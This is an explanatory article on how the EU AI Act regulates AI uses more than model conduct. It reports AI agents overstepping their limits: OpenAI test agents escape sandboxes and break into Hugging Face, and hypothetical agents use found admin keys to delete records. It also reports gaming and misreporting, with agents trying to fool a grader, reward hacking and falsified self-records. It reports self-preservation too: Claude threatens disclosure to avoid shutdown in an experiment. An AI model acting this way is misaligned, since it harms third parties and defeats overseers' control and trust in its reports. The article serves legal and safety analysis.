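# The EU AI Act and the gap between regulating AI use and regulating AI model conduct

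## What is the difference between regulating AI use and regulating model conduct?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of those duties depend on what an AI system is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has far more duties under the Act than one that sells a tool for polishing letters, even if both products use the same underlying model. The Act therefore mainly regulates use, as does most AI law elsewhere.

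Regulation of model conduct imposes duties based on what the model itself does and tends to do, whatever product it is used in. The difference matters because some recent harms did not come from a use anyone had chosen. In July 2026, while OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do so, and the test involved no customer or product. It is not obvious how such an event would fit into a law built around uses.

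### The parts and the parties

For example, a developer trains a large AI model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph of text. The model can write, translate, summarise and code, so it counts under the Act as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. A software firm then licenses the model and builds an office assistant on it by adding a chat window, connections to email, calendar and accounts, and standing instructions about tone and limits. The model together with these additions is an AI system.

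An accountancy practice then buys the assistant for its staff. As long as the assistant only answers questions, its outputs affect the outside world only when a person acts on them. It is an AI agent if a clerk can tell it to close the books for September and it then opens files, writes to suppliers and enters payments over many steps with little human direction.

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a model or system and place it on the market, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority. In the example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the accountancy practice is the deployer. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a developer sells an assistant built on its own model.

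A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The software firm might list its assistant's purpose as correspondence, scheduling and bookkeeping. If it began to market the same assistant for ranking job applicants, it would face heavier duties even though the model had not changed. Two assistants can also have identical intended purposes but behave differently, as when one stops because it lacks permission to open a file and the other looks for a way around the restriction. A regulator could not tell them apart by their stated purpose. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and these come closer to regulating conduct.

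### Misuse, failure and misbehaviour

Suppose a clerk at the accountancy practice asks the assistant for a forged supplier invoice, and it produces one. This is misuse, because a person wanted the harm and the system helped. If the assistant instead misreads 1,900 euros as 19,000 and pays a supplier ten times too much, it has failed at a task, as any faulty software can.

Suppose a clerk tells the assistant to close the September books, but one ledger is locked. The assistant finds a partner's password in an old email, uses it to open the ledger, finishes the job and leaves the log-in out of its summary. This is misbehaviour because nobody asked the assistant to use the password or omit the log-in, and it did not lack skill.

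*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that run powerful models in-house, defines autonomous AI misbehaviour as harmful actions that models take on their own initiative. Its examples include a model deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability, behaving well during evaluations while pursuing different goals in deployment, and trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) out of the company. The guide treats misuse by employees and contractors as a separate threat, and it does not cover errors that arise because a task exceeds a model's abilities.

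The definition of misbehaviour should include unauthorised conduct as well as harmful conduct. A model that logs in with a password it found may harm no one, but the practice would certainly want to know about it. Words such as "initiative" and "motive" here refer to patterns in a model's actions and in its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. They do not imply that the model has an inner life.

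The line between misuse and misbehaviour is less clear in practice. A clerk who writes "get it done, whatever it takes" has asked only for a result, but has arguably invited the shortcut. People can also be at fault when a model misbehaves. The software firm, for example, may have given the assistant access to every mailbox when it needed only one. Such carelessness does not turn misbehaviour into misuse, because the distinction depends on whether a person asked for the act itself.

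Each kind of harm calls for a different legal response. The law can pursue the person responsible for misuse, and it can require accuracy and testing to address failure. Neither response fits misbehaviour well, because no person intended the act and the assistant may score full marks on a quality test for closing the books.

A related distinction is between a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. In Delaney and colleagues' account, harm requires means, motive and opportunity. Means corresponds to capability, which companies measure with benchmarks. Motive is the closest of the three to propensity, and evidence of it comes from records of past misbehaviour and from "honeypot" tests, which offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Opportunity covers the permissions a model has and how closely people or other software watch it. For the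 office assistant, a rule about use mainly affects opportunity, because it governs where the assistant works and what it can access, and has much less effect on what the model is inclined to do with that access.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the victim of the best documented case of model misbehaviour so far. Two long accounts of it appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation.

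OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. To measure the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that its commercial products use to block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

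METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when agents in training runs began to leave notes for one another on an internal service and then found ways to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the gaps they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the communication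 between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

By 8 July agents had internet access again and had set up a new improvised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. On 10 July one agent posted working log-in credentials of Hugging Face users that it had found exposed online. From 11 to 13 July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face itself. They divided the work, and some acted as coordinators. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

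The damage to Hugging Face was limited. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets on the platform, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also used accounts on four other online services and broke into a test environment belonging to a cloud provider's customer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) noted soon afterwards in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that financial harm was limited and nobody was physically injured.

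Hardly any of this activity ended because OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the board stopped running for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The public learned of the incident in stages.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent system |
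| 20 July | OpenAI, to Hugging Face only | The likely link to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models' responsibility, during an internal test with reduced safeguards |
| 28 July | OpenAI | A correction: the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents' message board, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research | The technical report; the independent investigation |

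Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The later technical report dates the decisive alert to 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and attributes it to separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure.

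### What the agents were after

OpenAI's post of 21 July said that the models had sought test solutions in Hugging Face's database, and Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they were looking for answers to pass the test. After reading the messages and the agents' chains of thought, METR instead concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the agents' work was graded, so that they could fool the grader. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, but within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

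METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60% were mainly trying to understand the grader, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' work. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not check its classifications closely. OpenAI's August report still describes cheating by finding solutions online. METR's interpretation is better supported because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. Under that interpretation, the episode looks more like attempted deception than copying.

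The agents did not misunderstand the task. Their instructions allowed them to attack only a given target through a given weakness. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar passages and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part, but such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agent's own actions. All of these were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated grader and showed no sign of a plan to mislead human staff.

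METR's investigation has limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only a narrow span of dates, and METR says OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. Still, most of the findings used here rest on a nearly complete set of messages and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than outsiders have had for any comparable event.

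### Whose failure was it?

The Hugging Face incident involved both misbehaviour by the models and a lapse in test security by OpenAI, and a law could reasonably target either. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, removed their safeguards and set some tasks that nobody could solve. Its own review found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. These were consequential mistakes by people at OpenAI. But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and the task instructions ruled it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

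OpenAI's later experiments show how much a model's propensity can change while its capability stays the same. After the incident, the company built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. The company describes the experiments as partly preliminary, and METR had no remit to check the figure. If it is even roughly right, a regulator who examined only the commercial product would have seen a well-behaved system.

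The setting explains only part of the behavior. OpenAI also found that probing of forbidden infrastructure had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. In some cases the probing had earned a reward, and training reinforces behavior that earns a reward. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the score in a way its developers did not intend. Part of the propensity was therefore in the model before the test began, and the people who could have found it then worked at the developer.

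METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI. In an earlier report, which Arnold and Llerena quote, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

### Four legal tools

Lawmakers have four main tools for dealing with conduct of this kind, and each would have applied at a different point in the Hugging Face incident. A duty obliges a company to do something, such as assessing the risk that agents will leave a test environment before it launches tens of thousands of them. A standard fills in the technical detail, such as how strong the containment must be or who has to stop a run when an alert comes in. On 27 June, that decision fell to the on-call staff. Evaluations measure capability and, with more difficulty, propensity. OpenAI built its test for attacks on outside infrastructure only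 after its agents had carried one out, but a regulator could ask for such a test beforehand. Incident reports inform an authority of events on a timetable that the company does not choose. OpenAI published its account voluntarily, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that American state law obliged it to report the incident.

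## How does the AI Act's focus on intended purpose handle a misbehaving agent?

The AI Act's main duties for AI systems cover a misbehaving agent only if its provider intended it for one of a limited set of uses. They cover an agent sold to rank job applicants but may not cover the same agent sold to tidy an inbox, even if both delete records without permission. These duties don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

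### A product-safety law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and modelled it on EU product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a lift or a toy works out what the product is for, tests it for that use, documents the results and then sells it. This suits products that behave the same way after sale as they did in testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, argues that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk profile. Agents fit that assumption poorly because they plan over many steps and act in settings their makers never saw.

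The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the final Act keeps that structure. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and the Act leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. The Parliament and the Council added the separate chapter on general-purpose models when they amended the proposal, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

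Article 6 sets out two routes to high-risk status, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The first covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as software in a surgical robot. The second covers uses in the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. A standard example of the second route is software that sorts CVs.

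Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. An agent that does its assigned job by a forbidden method fits neither term well, since the customer is using it as the provider intended.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, a system stays high-risk even if a person is involved in its decisions, because that involvement does not change its intended purpose. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A provider might claim this exemption for an agent that only files job applications, but an agent that deleted some of them would be deciding who gets considered.

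The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, put similar weight on purpose for AI in products, describing a safety function as one that the provider intends. The amended definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. That test is based on consequences, but it does not help with an office agent that is not part of a regulated product.

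### The agent as a hiring tool

Suppose a software firm sells an AI agent for recruitment, and a retailer uses it to shortlist job applicants. A recruiter tells the agent to deliver the shortlist by Friday with no applications left open. The database will not close a vacancy while any application is incomplete, and 312 applications are incomplete. The agent finds an administrator's access key in a settings file, uses it to delete the 312 applications, ranks the remaining applicants and reports that it has processed every application. Nobody had asked the agent to delete applications or given it permission to do so.

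Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software firm must meet the full set of duties once the high-risk rules apply. Article 9 requires it to run a risk management system throughout the product's life, which means identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, dealing with them and regularly reviewing the results. The lost applications plausibly count as a risk to fundamental rights, since 312 people lose their chance of a job without anyone reading their files. The firm would therefore have to consider before the sale what the agent might do with access it was never meant to have. After the events of July 2026, the firm could hardly claim that an agent's use of stray credentials was unforeseeable.

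Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Keeping administrator keys out of the agent's reach is a design choice, so the risk of the agent using them qualifies. It is less clear whether the model's tendency to work around obstacles does, because a firm that licenses its model from another company often cannot retrain it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article does not deal adequately with harm from emergent behaviour that the provider did not anticipate. Article 9 also protects only the interests it names, so it would have little bearing on an agent that deleted stock lists.

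Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. The provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The recruitment agent could easily meet the accuracy requirement because it ranked every remaining applicant correctly. A test comparing its rankings with those of experienced recruiters would show nothing wrong.

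Gardhouse and colleagues find that accuracy and consistency are poor proxies for how well an agent behaves. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for right and wrong outputs, and many of the tasks people give to agents have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. In practice, testers measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness scores vary over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those scores. Many performance metrics also capture only what a system produces and not the process behind it, and in the recruitment case the whole problem lies in the process.

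The argument rests on a reading of the legal text and treats both misbehaviour and plain failure as performance problems. One of its main cases, an agent that ran an office vending machine and sold metal cubes below cost, is mostly a failure of skill. But the objection to using accuracy as a measure is stronger for misbehaviour alone, because a misbehaving agent often completes its task.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) makes a related objection to consistency. It argues that an agent's steady behaviour reflects steady operating conditions and does not predict what the agent will do in new or hostile ones. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest that conditions matter a great deal.

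The Act's robustness requirement comes closest to addressing the problem. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Recital 75, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior", and a regulator could build on that wording. The measures named in Article 15 itself are backups and fail-safe plans. A backup would restore the retailer's 312 files but would not prevent the deletion, because no component had failed. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that an agent's pursuit of goals in unintended ways remains largely out of scope.

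Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override or reverse the output, and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. For the recruitment agent, this would plausibly mean a log that shows each deletion as it happens and a button that ends the run.

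Such controls may not work well for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than people can follow, that someone must specify a kill switch's triggers in advance, and that some actions have no safe state to return to. These objections apply less to a simpler rule requiring a person's approval before any deletion, which the firm could adopt without predicting why the agent might delete something. The database would have to enforce that rule itself, though, or an agent with an administrator's key could bypass it. Every approval step also removes some of the autonomy that customers buy an agent for.

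The retailer, as deployer, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to competent people, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer does not have to implement them. They consider this a serious weakness, since the deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because a retailer that switched off an approval step would struggle to show that it had followed instructions to keep it on.

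### The same agent as an office assistant

Now suppose the firm sells the agent, unchanged, for correspondence, scheduling and filing. Its instructions, contracts and advertising exclude recruitment and the other Annex III uses. An accountancy practice tells the agent to clear the backlog of client queries by Friday. The agent finds an administrator's key, deletes 312 unanswered messages and reports that the backlog is clear.

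Some clients may miss a tax deadline as a result, and the harm could be as great as in the recruitment case. But the software firm has none of the high-risk duties, because the intended purpose is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| Duty | Hiring tool | Office assistant, high-risk uses clearly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 | None |
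| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Deployer's monitoring and suspension of use (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Now | Now |
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Now | Now |

Article 4 would help little because, as amended, it requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it. EU data protection law applies to both products if the deleted records contain personal data, and the accountancy practice may have a claim under its contract. If the agent runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer has separate duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues regard these duties as the Act's most significant response to such problems.

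### Why the ban on manipulation reaches so little

Article 5 applies to both versions of the agent because its bans do not depend on Annex III. One ban covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Deleting files does not manipulate anyone. The agent's claim to have processed every application was deceptive, and the recruiter may have relied on it, but the applicants lost their chance because of the deletion, not the claim. The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in to computers, so it did not manipulate anyone either. Many of the agents apparently hoped to fool a grader, but the ban does not cover this because it protects people and the grader was software.

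Gardhouse and colleagues describe a closer case from an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a simulated company, Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. If a deployed system did this to a real person, the ban in Article 5 might apply. Even then, the ban better fits a technique that someone designed into a product than one that a model came up with during a task.

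The Omnibus added a ban that a provider cannot avoid by stating a different intended purpose. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system meant to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

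This rule, in the strictest tier of the Act, covers what a system does. It mainly addresses misuse by people who request such images, and it does not cover agents that delete files or break into servers. But EU lawmakers could use the same formula for other conduct.

### When does a general-purpose assistant count as high-risk?

Few firms describe a general office agent as narrowly as the example assumes. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this classification if the advertising showed the assistant sorting CVs.

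That would change the result for many office assistants. If the software firm advertised its agent for any task in a business, the agent would be high-risk and the firm would owe the duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15, even though the accountancy practice only wanted help with letters. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, infers from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

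The test still depends on how the provider describes the agent, so two firms could sell identical agents and have very different duties because one had drafted its sales material more carefully. Consistently excluding a use does not stop the agent from deleting messages.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk. It answers that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing how to use the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider. Both positions can hold if a provider has clearly excluded recruitment and a customer uses the tool for it anyway. The customer may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

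Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions warned in a joint letter that the draft guidelines could impose duties on the wrong actors. The letter was dated 23 July, the Commission's consultation deadline after an extension from 23 June. There was no sign of a final version by early October 2026. Even final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as much-needed clarity, but until the Commission adopts it or a court rules, a provider can still argue that its own description settles the matter.

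### Later dates and a new Article 25

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its recitals, the technical standards for providers and the national bodies that would check compliance were behind schedule.

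The delay will last longer for some products. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A new underlying model would probably count as a significant change. A customer's decision to give the agent wider permissions probably would not, although it could affect the agent's conduct just as much.

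Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when someone changes a system after its release. If the accountancy practice started using its office assistant to rank job applicants, the practice would change the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The article does not obviously apply to an agent that starts ranking applicants without being asked. It applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and none of them would have changed anything.

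Under the Omnibus, the original provider must share technical documentation with the new one, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A known tendency to use stray credentials would surely count as a failure mode. The company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. Breaching either duty can lead to fines. These rules could give companies that build on a model evidence about its conduct, which they would otherwise know little about.

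However, the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, as the software firm in the example did. If the accountancy practice used the system for recruitment anyway, it would have the duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15, but Article 25(2) would not entitle it to the firm's records of earlier deletions.

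## What must makers of the most capable models do under the AI Act?

The developer of the model inside an office assistant has duties under the AI Act even if the firm that sells the assistant has almost none. If the model is among the most capable, its developer must test it, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and do not depend on what customers use the model for. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them and lists several kinds of model conduct to examine.

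### How ChatGPT changed the proposal

The Commission's original proposal had no rules for models. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that critics pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Thousands of products can use the same general-purpose model, so nobody can work out its risks by studying a single use. Uuk is not a neutral source, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was one of those critics and helped shape the later rules.

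The Council, which represents the member states, was the first to take up general-purpose AI. Its Slovenian presidency suggested treating it separately in November 2021, and the French presidency pursued the idea in 2022. By the end of that year, the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. ChatGPT's public release at about the same time made the question urgent. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed tiered rules for "foundation models", the researchers' term for large models that others build on. Negotiators merged the two positions that December.

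Uuk concludes that ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes systemic risk, the central concept of the new rules, as a hasty addition. The two accounts are compatible, because lawmakers had noticed the gap before ChatGPT but settled most of the detail in the year after its release.

### Which models are in the top tier

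Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard moves whenever a better model appears, so the Act adds a fixed threshold. According to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A computer performing a billion billion of these operations every second would take about four months to reach the threshold.

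A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the AI Office within two weeks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out. The two weeks can start before training ends if the provider already knows that the model will qualify. The provider may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a developer could not leave the systemic-risk tier by showing that a powerful model behaves well. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes.

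The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Carey lists the main criteria, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of business users. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A fairly small model that runs capable agents could therefore be included. None of the criteria concerns how a model tends to behave.

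The threshold may soon cover far more models than lawmakers expected. Carey counts around 25 models above it in 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will qualify within a few years. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that the threshold should change with technology, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

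### What makes a risk systemic

The duties concern "systemic risk", which must meet three conditions under Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

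An office assistant that deletes 312 messages in one accountancy practice does not meet this definition, but the same tendency in a model that runs inside thousands of products might. The link to capabilities narrows the definition further. Inventing sources is arguably not specific to the most advanced models, because models of every size do it. Hiding unauthorised steps over a long task fits the definition much better, because it takes skill that weaker models lack. The law therefore covers misbehaviour mainly where high capability makes it dangerous.

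### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give the firms that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Uuk notes that providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, as the chart of duties in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows.

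For models with systemic risk, Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision with the Act's definitions added, lists four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources";
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
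- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The phrase about sources matters for misbehaviour because the Code lists a model's propensities among those sources. The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should evaluate a model before they first put it on the market, and that the duties hold whether they supply it alone or inside a product. So a developer that sells its model inside an office assistant cannot avoid Article 55 by pointing out that the assistant is not high-risk.

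### From framework to report

Article 55 does not specify how to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 provides the detail. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers systemic-risk models, along with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. Companies that sign this part make ten commitments, most of which form a cycle that they must complete before releasing a model and repeat when circumstances change.

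The cycle starts with a framework, a company-wide document on how the developer manages systemic risk. The developer uses it to set out when it will run quick tests during training, which levels of risk it recognises and which safeguards each level requires. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It has to review the framework every year, or sooner if, for instance, a serious incident or a near miss suggests that the framework no longer works.

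For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. It has to compile its own list under five broad headings, such as risks to public security and to fundamental rights. Whatever else is on that list, every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

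It must also write scenarios of how each risk could come about.

For the analysis, the developer gathers outside information, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and evaluates the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, such as which tools it can use. The "and/or" gives the developer some room to argue that a particular risk needs no test of propensity, but the developer must always include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate".

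The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with the levels it set in its framework. It adds a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

Developers can mitigate risks by retraining the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, or giving access to a few vetted customers first. They can also remove training data that might teach a model to write misleading working notes, an example given in the Code. The separate security commitment defines "insider threats" to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by staff, and its listed measures include sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. These measures protect the model and its training.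 A sandbox that kept the weights in but let agents attack Hugging Face would have met that aim, and the developer would have to address the attack as a cyber offence or loss of control risk instead.

Finally, the developer must send the AI Office a report describing the model's propensities and intended behavior, justifying the finding that the risks are acceptable, and naming the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim version. Under the Code, the AI Office does not approve releases. The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

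The remaining commitments cover incident reports, record-keeping and the allocation of responsibility inside the company. One accepted way to allocate responsibility is to have an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or products. Such an executive might have been better placed than OpenAI's on-call staff to assess the alert of 27 June.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this in July 2025 because it limits outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

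### Model conduct in Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the Code, which explains what signatories should look for, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible origins, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. The definition doesn't mention a customer or an intended purpose, so even a model used for bookkeeping could meet it.

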